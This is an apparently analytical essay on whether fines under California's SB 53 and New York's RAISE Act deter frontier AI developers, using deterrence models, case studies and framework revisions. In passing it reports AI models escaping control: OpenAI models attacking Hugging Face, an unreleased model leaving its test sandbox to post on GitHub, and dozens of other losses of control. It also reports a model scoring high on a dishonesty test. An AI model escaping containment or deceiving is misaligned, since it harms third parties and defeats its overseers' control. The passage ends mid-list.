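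General law also does little about conduct that stays hidden. California could sue over the July attack because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and disclosed it publicly. If a model escapes and nobody outside the company notices, the Unfair Competition Law does not require the developer to tell anyone. With a broader reporting duty in SB 53, the state could have learned of the other 80 or so losses of control sooner, and in more detail than OpenAI has since provided.

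Even a company that wants to obey may not know what general law requires. Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, quotes Bonta's summary of it: "Don't do things that can hurt people without proper safeguards in place." An engineer could not learn from this which tests need an isolated network or how many people should watch them. OpenAI could also argue that an accident during internal research is not a business practice.

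In *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986), Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed that an unclear standard can lead a company to take either too little care or too much. A careless company may still win in court, which reduces its incentive to be careful. But extra precautions also lower a company's chance of losing, so it may take more of them than a clear rule would require. The invented figures below show how the size of the penalty affects the company's choice. The last three columns add the cost of the safeguards to the expected penalty.

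| Safeguards | Cost | Chance of a penalty | Total if the penalty is $1 million | Total if it is $40 million | Total if it is $300 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $0 | 30% | $0.3 million | $12 million | $90 million |
| Better | $5 million | 15% | $5.15 million | $11 million | $50 million |
| Thorough | $10 million | 5% | $10.05 million | $12 million | $25 million |

The company chooses basic safeguards when the penalty is $1 million, better ones at $40 million and thorough ones at $300 million. A larger penalty leads it to spend more only if it believes that spending more will improve its chances in court. If it has no idea which safeguards a judge would value, its chance of a penalty might be 30 percent whatever it spends, and it would choose the cheapest option at every penalty level. A specific duty in an AI law, such as running the tests in a published framework, helps because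 the company then knows what to spend the money on.

Cases under general state law can also take years. The *Johnson & Johnson* case lasted almost seven, from the state's lawsuit in 2016 until the US Supreme Court refused to hear the company's appeal in 2023. If a company values money a year from now at 10 percent less than money today, it would count a penalty that far away as only about half as large as an immediate one. The attorney general also has to sue to collect a fine under SB 53, so a disputed case under that Act might not be much faster. But a judge could decide quickly whether a company had published a required document, while a claim that its testing was unreasonably dangerous would need experts, internal records and probably a full trial.

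The result is also hard to predict. Johnson & Johnson lost the case about its implants, but in November 2021 a California judge ruled for the company and three other drugmakers in a case that blamed them for the opioid epidemic. That same month, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against the company over opioids. Courts have even less experience with AI agents that attack strangers' computers, so a developer could reasonably put OpenAI's chance of winning anywhere from poor to good.

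One advantage of general law over the AI laws is that Congress is less likely to override it. The House draft covers state laws aimed at AI development, and a ban on deceptive business practices is not one of them. But OpenAI could still argue that a court order telling it how to test its models does what such a federal law was meant to prevent.

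## Costs of enforcement other than the fine

Enforcement usually costs a company more than the fine. If the other costs (L) are large enough, cutting the fine hardly changes a developer's calculation. Research on other industries suggests that L can be many times the fine, but mainly when a company has harmed the people it does business with.

### What L contains

Some of these costs begin with an accusation, and others need a formal finding that the company broke the law.

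| Cost | What sets it off |
|---|---|
| Legal fees and management time | An investigation or a lawsuit |
| Internal documents becoming public | Usually a lawsuit, whoever wins |
| Lost customers | News of the accusation |
| Lost public contracts | Often a finding, though an agency can simply choose another supplier |
| Harder fundraising or stock market listing | A pending case, if it is serious enough that investors must hear of it |
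| Staff departures | Whatever the staff believe happened |
| Private suits | An accusation is enough to sue, but a finding makes it easier to win |
| Stricter law later | A public incident |

Private suits are the consequence of enforcement that most clearly depends on a finding that the company broke the law. California courts presume that a company was negligent if it violated a statute and the violation caused the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent. A company that settles without admitting wrongdoing avoids giving future plaintiffs that advantage, which is one reason so many settle.

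A state can tighten its law without waiting for a court to find a violation. Governor Newsom published his proposals to tighten SB 53 about four months after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, before any court had ruled on the attack. But a new law binds every developer, so the company at fault bears only part of the burden and is not put at a disadvantage to its rivals. The prospect of stricter law is therefore a weak deterrent for any single company.

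Because an accusation is more likely than a finding, the two kinds of cost need separate probabilities. If a is the chance of a public accusation, L₁ the cost of being accused and L₂ the extra cost of a finding, a violator expects to lose

a × L₁ + p × (F + L₂)

Suppose a is 0.4, p is 0.1, L₁ is $5 million and L₂ is $10 million. The violator expects to lose $4 million if the fine is $10 million, and $3.1 million if the fine is $1 million. Cutting the fine by 90 percent therefore reduces the expected loss by less than a quarter.

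That overstates the deterrence because innocent companies get accused too. OpenAI says it complied with SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, but it still had to answer the Midas Project in public. If a company that obeys the law has a 0.2 chance of being accused, complying saves it only half of the $2 million in expected accusation costs. Complying then saves it $3 million in total under the higher fine and $2.1 million under the lower one, a drop of 30 percent.

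### Facebook's $5 billion settlement

Facebook's privacy scandal shows how the costs can arrive in practice. In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had gained access to the data of some 50 million Facebook users. The company lost $35 billion in market value, as Shen reported in *Why Facebook Suddenly Shed $35 Billion in Value* (2018). A week later the FTC confirmed that it was investigating, and the shares fell another 5 percent, according to Shen's *Facebook Stock Is in the Red for the Year* (2018). By then Facebook was worth $439 billion, nearly $100 billion less than before the first reports, and the FTC had yet to find anything. (The shares made up the whole loss within two months.)

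In July 2019, news broke that the FTC had agreed to settle with Facebook for $5 billion, the largest civil penalty in the agency's history. The National Interest put that at 9 percent of Facebook's 2018 revenue and about 23 percent of its profit. Facebook's shares closed up 1.8 percent that day, according to SBS's *Facebook shares rise after $5bn settlement with US government*. The rise added about $10 billion to the company's value, roughly twice the fine. MIT Technology Review attributed the rise to the deal's terms, which did not change how Facebook collected and shared data.

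The rise in Facebook's share price means only that the settlement was better than investors had feared, not that the fine cost nothing. Facebook had already set aside $3 billion for it that spring, so investors had taken much of the loss into account. The gain was also brief, and the shares opened lower the following Monday, as Axios noted in *Facebook shareholders breathe sigh of relief on $5 billion FTC fine* (2019).

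Rohit Chopra, one of the two FTC commissioners who voted against the deal, thought the penalty too small. His reasoning was similar to Becker's, in that he wrote that "breaking the law has to be riskier than following it." *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019) argued that the majority had never estimated what Facebook gained from its violations, and that the company's potential exposure was probably far greater than $5 billion. In a 2012 case against Google, by contrast, the FTC had obtained more than five times the company's gains.

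The case also made embarrassing internal records public. According to Chopra, they showed that Facebook let apps collect excessive user data if the apps spent enough on its advertising, and cut off apps that spent less.

Private suits followed. Facebook paid users $725 million to settle privacy claims, according to Value the Markets' *Settlement reached in investors’ lawsuit against Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg*. Shareholders sued the directors of Meta, Facebook's parent company, to make them repay the FTC penalty and other costs. Before the trial, lawyers questioned 27 witnesses under oath, including Mark Zuckerberg, PPC Land reported. The directors settled after one day of testimony. In April 2026 a court approved the $190 million settlement, which insurers will pay, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026).

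Meta receives that $190 million, less lawyers' fees, so the company lost executives' time and privacy more than money in the suit. The suit also shows that L can depend on F. Shareholders had a reason to spend years suing over a $5 billion penalty, but hardly anyone would sue a board over a $1 million one. A legislature that lowers the maximum fine therefore reduces L as well.

### Accounting fraud and pollution

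Researchers in the larger studies of reputation measure how far a company's shares fall, relative to the market, on days with news of its misconduct. They subtract the legal penalties from that loss in value and count the rest as reputational damage, meaning the profits investors expect the company to lose because others will trust it less.

*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) measured the losses of all 585 American companies that federal authorities pursued between 1978 and 2002 for misstating their accounts. These companies lost 38 percent of their market value on average. About a quarter of the loss was a correction of share prices that the false accounts had inflated. Fines and legal settlements accounted for 9 percent of the loss, and damage to reputation accounted for the remaining two thirds, more than seven times as much as the legal penalties.

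That remainder may include more than reputational loss. Investors who learn that managers faked the accounts may also conclude that the managers are incompetent, and a third of the companies went bankrupt during the study period. But the reputational loss is so much larger than the fines that it would probably still exceed them after generous deductions for both factors.

The result for pollution is almost the opposite. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* that companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, so damage to their reputations explained little of the loss. Mirova's *Do polluting firms pay a reputational price, or just the fine?* summarises the figures in the table's right-hand column.

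| | Accounting fraud | Environmental violations |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 585, from 1978 to 2002 | 478, from 1980 to 2000 |
| Average share price fall at the first news | 25 percent in one day | 1.7 percent in two days, for allegations |
| Average fine or damages | $23.5 million | $13.2 million, plus $93.6 million for compliance or cleanup where required |
| Reputation's share of the loss | About two thirds | About a fifth at most, and statistically indistinguishable from zero |

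*Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the pollution study with newer cases and again found no significant loss of reputation. The earlier cases came from a single newspaper and ended before social media, which might have made reputation matter more. The newer study also found that average penalties had risen in dollars but fallen relative to companies' market value. A fixed $1 million ceiling likewise shrinks relative to the value of an AI developer as the company grows.

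The usual explanation for the difference is that fraud hurts the people a company deals with, while pollution hurts strangers. An investor who has seen a company's false accounts will demand a higher return before lending to it again. A steel mill that pollutes a distant river can still supply its customers with good steel. The fraud study supports this explanation, because reputational losses were larger at companies that relied more on promises their partners had to take on trust.

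In the same study, shares fell 25 percent on average at the first public sign of trouble, 14 percent when a company announced an investigation, and 5 percent when regulators resolved the case. Most of the damage came before any formal finding, as it did at Facebook. But investors react to an accusation partly because they expect a finding to follow. If nobody expected the state to win, an accusation would presumably do less harm, so a high value of a can't fully make up for a low p.

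### Which kind of violation a developer commits

A breach of a frontier AI law could resemble either fraud or pollution, depending on whom it endangers.

Suppose a developer skips a test for biological weapons, which raises the chance of a catastrophe killing 1,000 Americans by one percentage point. The expected harm is ten deaths, which is a lot for one skipped test. But spread over some 340 million people, the added risk to any one customer is about three in 100 million, and few people would give up a useful product over that. To its customers, the developer has behaved like the steel mill, even though they are among the possible victims.

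A false statement about how the developer controls its AI agents is more like fraud. Businesses give these agents access to their files, accounts and computer systems but cannot inspect how the developer trained or tested the agents. A bank that learned its supplier had lied about monitoring would have good reason to switch if a rival's model was about as good. A missed filing deadline probably resembles neither, since it endangers no one directly and customers learn little about the product from it.

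OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion and are preparing to list on a stock exchange, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). If a fraud-like violation reduced that value by only 0.1 percent, the loss would be $1 billion, or 1,000 times the fine for a first violation. The 1.7 percent fall from the pollution study (which would give $17 billion) should not be applied here, because the polluters' losses mostly reflected the legal penalties investors expected them to pay. If the maximum penalty is $1 million, that part of the loss would be close to zero.

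L is therefore likely to be smallest for hidden violations that endanger strangers. The frontier laws exist to prevent these violations, so reputation is probably a weak substitute for a larger fine.

### Publicity about workplace safety

People other than customers and investors can also punish a company. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, began issuing press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded about $40,000. Employers just above and just below that cutoff had committed similar violations, so comparing them isolates the effect of the publicity. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used this comparison to test whether a press release about one workplace changed others.

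*Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) found that when OSHA issued a press release about one workplace's violations, violations at other workplaces within about five kilometres fell by 73 percent, and injuries fell too. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement. In slides from a later talk, Johnson (2022) showed that the effect extended up to 50 kilometres and was larger where local newspapers were strong.

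Employers improved only where unions were strong, so Johnson concluded that they were trying to avoid costly responses from their workers. Fear of customers does not seem to explain the improvement. Few AI researchers belong to a union, but the best can easily get a job at a competitor, which gives them a similar kind of power. For a violation that endangers strangers, a developer may have more to fear from its staff than from its customers. But staff can only react to what they know about, and some may care more about building the next model before competitors do.

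The fines in these cases were tiny for a large employer. That is encouraging for laws with low maximum fines, because a small fine gave the agency something to announce, and most of the deterrence came from the announcement. The fine may still be necessary, since in the study of paper mills only fines had a detectable effect on other companies. However, an OSHA press release told people about a local factory they would otherwise not have read about, whereas journalists covered the Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI without the state's help, so an official announcement would add less in a case like that.

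SB 53 makes little use of publicity. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on critical safety incidents, but the information will be anonymised and combined, so readers won't learn which companies were involved. The attorney general can still announce a case, as Bonta did with OpenAI.

### Spending against the RAISE Act's sponsor

People in the AI industry have spent a lot on the politics of these laws, which seems odd if fines of $1 million are trivial. They may have done so because they expect L to be large.

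The clearest example is Alex Bores, the New York State Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in 2026. Two networks of super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, spent a combined $21.3 million on his primary, which he lost in June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), an account of an analysis by The Intercept. Leading the Future opposed Bores, and Public First, which Anthropic has helped to fund, supported him.

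That sum would pay the maximum fine for 21 first violations of the RAISE Act, or for seven later ones. Even under the higher ceilings the legislature passed in 2025, it would have covered two first violations. The comparison makes the argument look a little stronger than it is, because part of the money supported Bores.

Leading the Future's resources go well beyond one race. NOTUS reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife each gave it $12.5 million in 2025, and that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz personally gave the same. *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026) reports that the network had raised more than $140 million by April 2026. Campaign Legal Center counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups on all sides of the industry before the midterm elections.

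Fear of these costs could explain some of the donations. Even a developer that intends to obey the law may be accused of breaking it, and critics can check every document it must publish. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of violating SB 53 only because the law had turned OpenAI's promises into legal duties. But the donors include investors, who would bear such costs only indirectly, and a company worried about accusations has easier remedies, such as promising less in its framework.

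Compliance costs are a weaker explanation for the spending in 2026. The final RAISE Act requires almost the same documents that the large developers already have to produce under SB 53. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models, which could have delayed a product worth billions. The ban may well explain the lobbying against the bill, but it cannot explain why the campaign continued after the March amendments removed it.

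The timing and the office point to later laws. By the June primary, Hochul had signed the RAISE Act and lawmakers had cut its fines, so defeating Bores could no longer change either. As a member of Congress, however, he could have worked on a federal AI law or opposed a bill to override the state ones. His defeat also warns other legislators, and Leading the Future still reported $34 million in cash in October. (Bores told The Intercept that the spending had helped to draw attention to AI, so the warning may not have worked entirely as intended.)

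As a rough calculation, suppose that $10 million of such spending lowers a candidate's chance of winning by ten percentage points, and that the candidate's presence in Congress would raise the chance of a costly federal law by one percentage point. The spending then lowers the chance of that law by 0.1 percentage points, so it pays off only if the law would cost the donors more than $10 billion. No plausible series of $1 million fines would add up to that much. A law that delayed or blocked new models could cost that much, since $10 billion is half a percent of the combined value of OpenAI and Anthropic.

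The spending is therefore good evidence that donors fear regulation, but not that they fear being punished for violating it. A company that expected to obey every rule and never pay a fine could still fight a law because obeying it would be expensive.

### Companies that supported the laws

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, shortly before the legislature's final votes, and developers also backed Illinois SB 315 even though it requires yearly audits. OpenAI opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the attack on Hugging Face. Brockman, OpenAI's president, made his donations personally, so he and the company were not necessarily pursuing the same policy.

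A developer that already publishes a safety policy gives up little by supporting a law that requires one, and the law stops competitors from saving money by publishing nothing. Anthropic made part of this argument in its first letter on SB 1047. In Becker's terms, such a company has a small G for the law's routine duties, so it would probably comply at almost any level of F or L.

Critics could read the same support as a sign that the laws require too little, and a company's endorsement doesn't show which reading is right. Newsom's November proposals would be a harder test of that support, because a developer that backed them would accept a burden it can't avoid by rewriting its own framework.

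## When a smaller penalty still changes behaviour

A lower fine changes what a developer does only if the old fine was enough to make it obey and the new one is not. The reduction makes no difference for duties that cost so little that the developer would obey under either fine, or so much that it would obey under neither.

### The range that a cut affects

Write F₀ for the fine before a cut and F₁ for the fine after it. A developer complies before the cut when G, its gain from the violation, is less than p × (F₀ + L), and after the cut when G is less than p × (F₁ + L). The cut therefore changes its conduct only when

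p × (F₁ + L) ≤ G < p × (F₀ + L)

Suppose that p is 0.1, L is $20 million, and lawmakers cut the fine from $10 million to $1 million, as New York did with the maximum for a first violation. The cut changes a developer's behaviour only if its gain from a violation is between $2.1 million (0.1 × $21 million) and $3.0 million (0.1 × $30 million). A developer that would gain $500,000 obeys the rule under either fine, and one that would gain $50 million breaks it under either.

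The values of p and L are assumptions, because these laws have no record of fines to estimate them from. The table varies one assumption at a time and keeps the cut the same.

| Assumptions | Gains affected by the cut | Width of the range | Top divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1, L = $20 million, one violation | $2.1–3.0 million | $0.9 million | 1.4 |
| p = 0.03 | $0.63–0.90 million | $0.27 million | 1.4 |
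| p = 0.3 | $6.3–9.0 million | $2.7 million | 1.4 |
| L = $0 | $0.1–1.0 million | $0.9 million | 10 |
| L = $200 million | $20.1–21.0 million | $0.9 million | 1.04 |
| 10 violations | $3–12 million | $9 million | 4 |
| 100 violations | $12–102 million | $90 million | 8.5 |

L moves the range up or down but doesn't widen it. The number of violations matters most, because the fine is multiplied by it. In the last row, the state brings all 100 violations in a single case, so the developer bears L once, and G is its total gain from all 100. If a court counted each day of sale as a violation, the developer would reach 100 violations in a little over three months.

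The final column matters because the gains from breaking different rules vary widely. Suppose these gains are spread evenly over the five powers of ten from $10,000 to $1 billion, with as many between $1 million and $10 million as between $10 million and $100 million. The penalty cut then changes behaviour for about 3 percent of duties in the first row, 20 percent when L is zero, 19 percent when a court counts 100 violations, and less than half a percent when L is $200 million.

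The calculation treats compliance as all or nothing, so it slightly understates the harm of the cut. A developer that promised eight tests can skip one or all of them. If it already skips some, a lower fine may lead it to skip more, but the calculation counts it as a violator either way.

### Four duties under the old and new fines

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what the state laws' main duties cost a frontier developer. The closest figures are for the EU AI Act. Besides the estimate of €400,000 for some systems, *Red Teaming AI Policy* cites an estimate of up to 17 percent of development costs. For a model that cost $500 million to train, that would be up to $85 million, roughly 200 times the other estimate, so neither is a reliable guide to frontier models.

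The gains in the next table are therefore assumptions too. L is $20 million throughout. The values of p for the missing framework and the skipped test come from the earlier illustration of how visible each breach is.

| Duty | Assumed gain from breaking it | p | Largest gain a $10 million fine deters | Largest gain a $1 million fine deters | Is the breach deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | $0.5 million | 0.34 | $10.2 million | $7.1 million | Before and after the cut |
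| Report an incident that no outsider knows about | $2.5 million | 0.1 | $3.0 million | $2.1 million | Only before the cut |
| Run a test promised in the framework | $1.5 million | 0.03 | $0.9 million | $0.6 million | Never |
| Delay a release by 30 days, as promised in the framework | $53 million | 0.1 | $3.0 million | $2.1 million | Never |

Publishing a framework is cheap and a missing one is easy to notice, so a fine of $1 million is enough unless L is below about $500,000. The duty to publish a report with each new model may cost even less to meet. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that developers would already comply if they disclose the required information in their system or model cards (the safety reports they release with a model).

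It is harder to tell whether the gain from not reporting an incident falls inside the affected range. Filling in the form costs almost nothing, so a developer who stays silent mainly avoids awkward questions. A gain of $2.5 million is inside the range, but $1 million would be below it and $5 million above it. California keeps the reports confidential, which reduces the gain from silence.

Companies sometimes disclose incidents when no law requires it. In July, KQED reported that OpenAI had disclosed two escapes by its AI models within two days. One was the attack on Hugging Face, which the victim had already made public. In the other, an unreleased model left its isolated test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed such failures. The other companies may have had none, or they may have decided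 they had more to gain by staying silent.

The fine doesn't deter the company from skipping the promised test because p, the chance of a penalty, is so low. Better detection could change that without a higher fine. Darapaneni and colleagues calculate the chance that a yearly audit finds a fault when the auditor checks 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots 80 percent of the faults in those it checks. It is 32 percent in one year and 69 percent over three. If an auditor were as likely to find a skipped test, and the other steps towards a penalty didn't change, p would be about 0.05 after one audit and 0.12 after three. The $1 million fine would then deter gains of up to $1.1 million after one audit and $2.4 million after three. Three audits would therefore be enough to deter the company from skipping the $1.5 million test, even with the reduced fine.

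### How long a delay the fine can enforce

None of the three state laws requires a developer to postpone a release, but a developer's own framework can. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards reduce that risk enough. Keeping this commitment could delay a release by weeks.

The longest delay that a fine can enforce is the break-even delay, which is the expected sanction divided by the company's profit from each day of early release. Suppose a new model raises a company's sales by 10 percent and half of the extra revenue is profit. A company with $13 billion in annual revenue then gains about $1.8 million for each day it releases early. If it has promised a delay longer than the break-even delay, the company profits by releasing early.

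| Annual revenue | Gain per day | Break-even delay, one violation: $10 million fine → $1 million fine | Break-even delay, 100 violations: $10 million fine → $1 million fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $68,000 | 44 days → 31 days | 4 years → 175 days |
| $13 billion | $1.8 million | 40 hours → 28 hours | 57 days → 7 days |
| $30 billion | $4.1 million | 18 hours → 12 hours | 25 days → 3 days |

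If a court counts one violation, the original $10 million fine could not have made a company of OpenAI's size wait even two days, so the cut removed almost no deterrence. If it counts 100 violations, the old fine could have made the company wait eight weeks, while the new fine can make it wait only one week. A serious extra round of testing might take about two to eight weeks, so in that case the cut could matter a great deal.

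### Promising less

A developer that finds a promise too expensive doesn't have to break it. It can take the promise out of its framework, as SB 53 allows. Let D be what this costs the company in staff time and criticism. The developer keeps the promise only if

G < p × (F + L) and G < D

Suppose D is $1 million and the other values are the same as in the first example. A developer that would save $2.5 million by dropping a test then withdraws its promise to run the test, whether the fine is the larger or the smaller one. Cutting the fine changes what happens to this kind of promise only if D is above $2.1 million. A higher fine can even lead developers to promise less in their frameworks, because it raises the cost of breaking a promise but not the cost of withdrawing one.

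Microsoft's framework has the clearest example of a company lowering a promise to match the law. The company used to promise a discussion every six months of how the framework might need to improve, but in February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) records that Microsoft attributed the new timing to "regulatory obligations" in its list of changes. Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which calls for an assessment at least every twelve months.

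Other companies made larger changes:

- OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones.
- Google DeepMind removed a number from one of its danger thresholds in 2025. AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from its 2020–2024 rate became progress substantially accelerating from historical rates.
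- In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to pause training whenever it lacked the required safeguards. It now promises to delay only in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.
- In 2026 Meta changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", provided that the mitigations bring the risk down to moderate.
- xAI dropped a numerical limit on dishonesty in June 2026.

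Gallagher reports that xAI had promised in August 2025 not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. A later model scored 49 percent.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of outside experts grades AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger limits. Some made the pledge depend on what competitors do.

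Competition explains this retreat better than fines do. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that the policy created enormous pressure to declare that the company's models lacked dangerous abilities. Crossing a threshold would have forced a slowdown while competitors kept building, so G in the formula had become very large. Several of the changes came before any state law was in force. Anthropic's pause promise was in a voluntary policy with no fine attached, and a $10 million fine would probably not have saved it.

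Zhu measured how common weakening is by comparing twelve pairs of consecutive frameworks from seven companies, line by line. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75 percent weakened, removed or relocated one. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments, nearly half of them in Meta's 2026 revision and Anthropic's version 3.0. If they count as strengthening, just under half of all the changes were weakenings. The frameworks have therefore grown longer while many of their older promises have become softer. (AI models helped with the coding, and nobody but Zhu checked it by hand.)

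The share of weakenings was 78 percent in revisions published before SB 53 took effect and 72 percent in later ones. With only six revisions in each group, the difference is weak evidence about the law's influence. The split between the groups is also unclear, because xAI published one of the "before" versions on December 30, 2025, two days before the law took effect and presumably with the law in mind.

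Zhu also found that companies' own accounts of their changes failed to clearly identify 70 percent of weakenings, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. The gap nearly disappears if a vague mention of the affected topic counts as disclosure. Either way, a critic who relies on the company's account will miss many changes, which keeps D low. SB 53 requires companies to justify a material change but not to list the commitments that changed. Requiring them to publish such a list, as Zhu proposes, would give companies more reason to keep their promises even if the fine stayed at $1 million.

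### What developers did under SB 53

The law did prompt companies to publish documents. Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) on December 19, 2025, 13 days before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, almost five months after the law took effect. Both companies kept their older policies for practices that go beyond what the law requires.

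OpenAI probably relied on the Preparedness Framework to satisfy SB 53 until May, and Fortune (2026) described the framework's commitments as legally binding when reporting the February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. The document OpenAI now designates for California's law is meant to meet "baseline legal requirements", and some of its wording would be hard to violate. For instance, it says the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", which OpenAI would not violate even if it never consulted one.

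The document does commit OpenAI to evaluating covered models before deployment, writing down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and reviewing the framework at least once a year. An attorney general could enforce those promises.

Anthropic revised its legal framework three times between March and July 2026, changing risk tiers or thresholds each time. It published a list of the changes, but it had withdrawn the earlier texts by the time Zhu collected the documents, so outsiders could not easily check whether the new thresholds were weaker.

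The law did add fines for false statements and required reports to the state, including summaries of risks from developers' internal use of their models, normally due every three months. Much of the rest was already standard practice among the large developers. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill and wrote that its requirements would formalise what Anthropic and many competitors, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, already did. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, made the same point in Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025). According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS, this overlap with existing practice is partly why the modest bills passed and the more ambitious ones failed.

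For a practice that a company would follow anyway, G is zero or negative and any fine is large enough. Anthropic argued that the law would matter later, because without it competition would tempt developers to cut back their safety programmes. That is a good reason to have a penalty, but whether the penalty is large enough will only become clear when G rises. Two months after Anthropic published its compliance framework, competition led it to drop the pause promise, which the law did not cover.

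### Why the law's effect is hard to isolate

Companies published more in 2026, but SB 53 was only one of several possible causes. The EU's duties for general-purpose models also applied, and OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for both California and the EU. Microsoft referred to "regulatory obligations" without naming a law. Models also became much more capable during the year, which would have given companies reasons to revise their policies even without new laws.

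There is no good comparison group either. SB 53 took effect for every large frontier developer on the same day. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai have not published a full safety framework, according to the Future of Life Institute, but they work under Chinese regulation and differ from OpenAI and Google in many other ways.

Measuring the effect of the smaller fine is harder still, because no developer has worked under the larger one. Even if researchers could show that SB 53 changed behaviour, they would not know whether a $10 million maximum would have changed it more.

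The most useful evidence may come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which each describe their approach to the same risks in two documents, one backed by fines and one the company intends to be voluntary. Gallagher says Anthropic's legal document is the thinner of its two, which fits the idea that liability leads companies to promise less. But a compliance document also has a narrower purpose, so a company might write it more briefly even if nobody could enforce it.

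California could reduce the problem by requiring more detailed frameworks. The study that Ziosi co-wrote lists the level of detail among the choices the state still has to make in carrying out SB 53. A developer cannot delete a promise the state requires, so the size of the fine would matter again for those promises.

### Companies that obey because it is the law

*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) divides theories of legal compliance into two groups. Instrumental theories, such as Becker's, explain obedience by incentives. Normative theories explain it by people's attitudes and beliefs about the law. To include the latter in the calculation, let m be the amount a developer would give up to avoid breaking the law, even if it were certain to escape punishment. It then complies when

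G < p × (F + L) + m

If m is $5 million, the affected range in the first example moves from $2.1–3.0 million to $7.1–8.0 million, but its width stays the same. A company with limited respect for the law will therefore keep complying with cheap duties however large the cut, but may stop complying with expensive ones. Only a company that would never knowingly break the law, whatever the gain, is unaffected by the fine.

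American corporate law gives directors a reason to behave like that company. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, and a Delaware court held in the *Massey Energy* case (2011) that directors breach their duty if they knowingly cause a company to seek profit by breaking the law. That rule applies whatever the size of the fine. In 1982, by contrast, the legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued that managers should violate economic regulations when it is profitable, because the penalty already reflects the harm. Their argument doesn't apply to a $1 million maximum penalty for conduct that could contribute to a catastrophe, because that penalty plainly doesn't match the harm.

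The Delaware rule is strongest when the duty is clear, because a board that decides to publish no framework knows it is breaking the law. But if its lawyers say that an ambiguous promise doesn't apply, a board can believe it is obeying, as OpenAI says it did with GPT-5.3-Codex. Even a law-abiding company may therefore do little more than the most favourable reading of its framework requires.

### Small fines as prices

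A small fine might also weaken the sense of obligation that m represents. The best-known evidence is Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), a 20-week experiment at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. In the fifth week, six centres began charging parents 10 shekels, then a little under $3, for each child they collected more than ten minutes late. The monthly fee for day care was 1,400 shekels.

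After six centres introduced the fine, the number of late parents rose over the following weeks and settled at almost twice its earlier level, whereas Becker's model predicts a fall. Lateness at the four centres without a fine barely changed. The six centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week, but parents kept arriving late as often as they had while it was in force.

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. The fine may have turned a teacher's favour into a service that parents could buy without guilt. Or it may have shown parents that the worst that could happen was less serious than they had feared.

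Setting a fine for developers backfires if it reduces m by more than it adds to the expected sanction. With p at 0.1, a $1 million fine adds only $100,000, so a small loss of respect for the law would cancel it out. A $10 million fine adds $1 million, so it is less likely to backfire. *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, another 2000 paper by the same two economists, found a similar pattern with rewards. On a 50-question test, students who earned a tenth of a shekel per correct answer got about 23 right, compared with 28 for those who earned nothing per answer and 35 for those who earned a full shekel. If AI companies react in the same way, a cut from $10 million to $1 million weakens deterrence more than the range suggests.

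There are good reasons to doubt that the day-care findings apply to AI developers. The day-care centres added the charge to a parent's bill without accusing anyone, whereas a developer pays a civil penalty only after the attorney general has publicly sued it. The Haifa parents could also be sure they would pay only 10 shekels, while California's lawsuit against OpenAI has shown developers that they can face worse than the maximum penalty in SB 53. And a large company's lawyers routinely put a price on legal risk, so there may be less guilt for a fine to remove.

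### Estimating the deterrence an amendment removes

Anyone assessing an amendment to one of these laws can combine the calculations above as follows.

1. List each duty in the old and new texts. If the amendment deletes a duty, set its new expected sanction to zero, apart from anything that general state law adds.
2. Estimate a low and a high value of G for each duty. Include the value of an earlier release, which is often the largest part.
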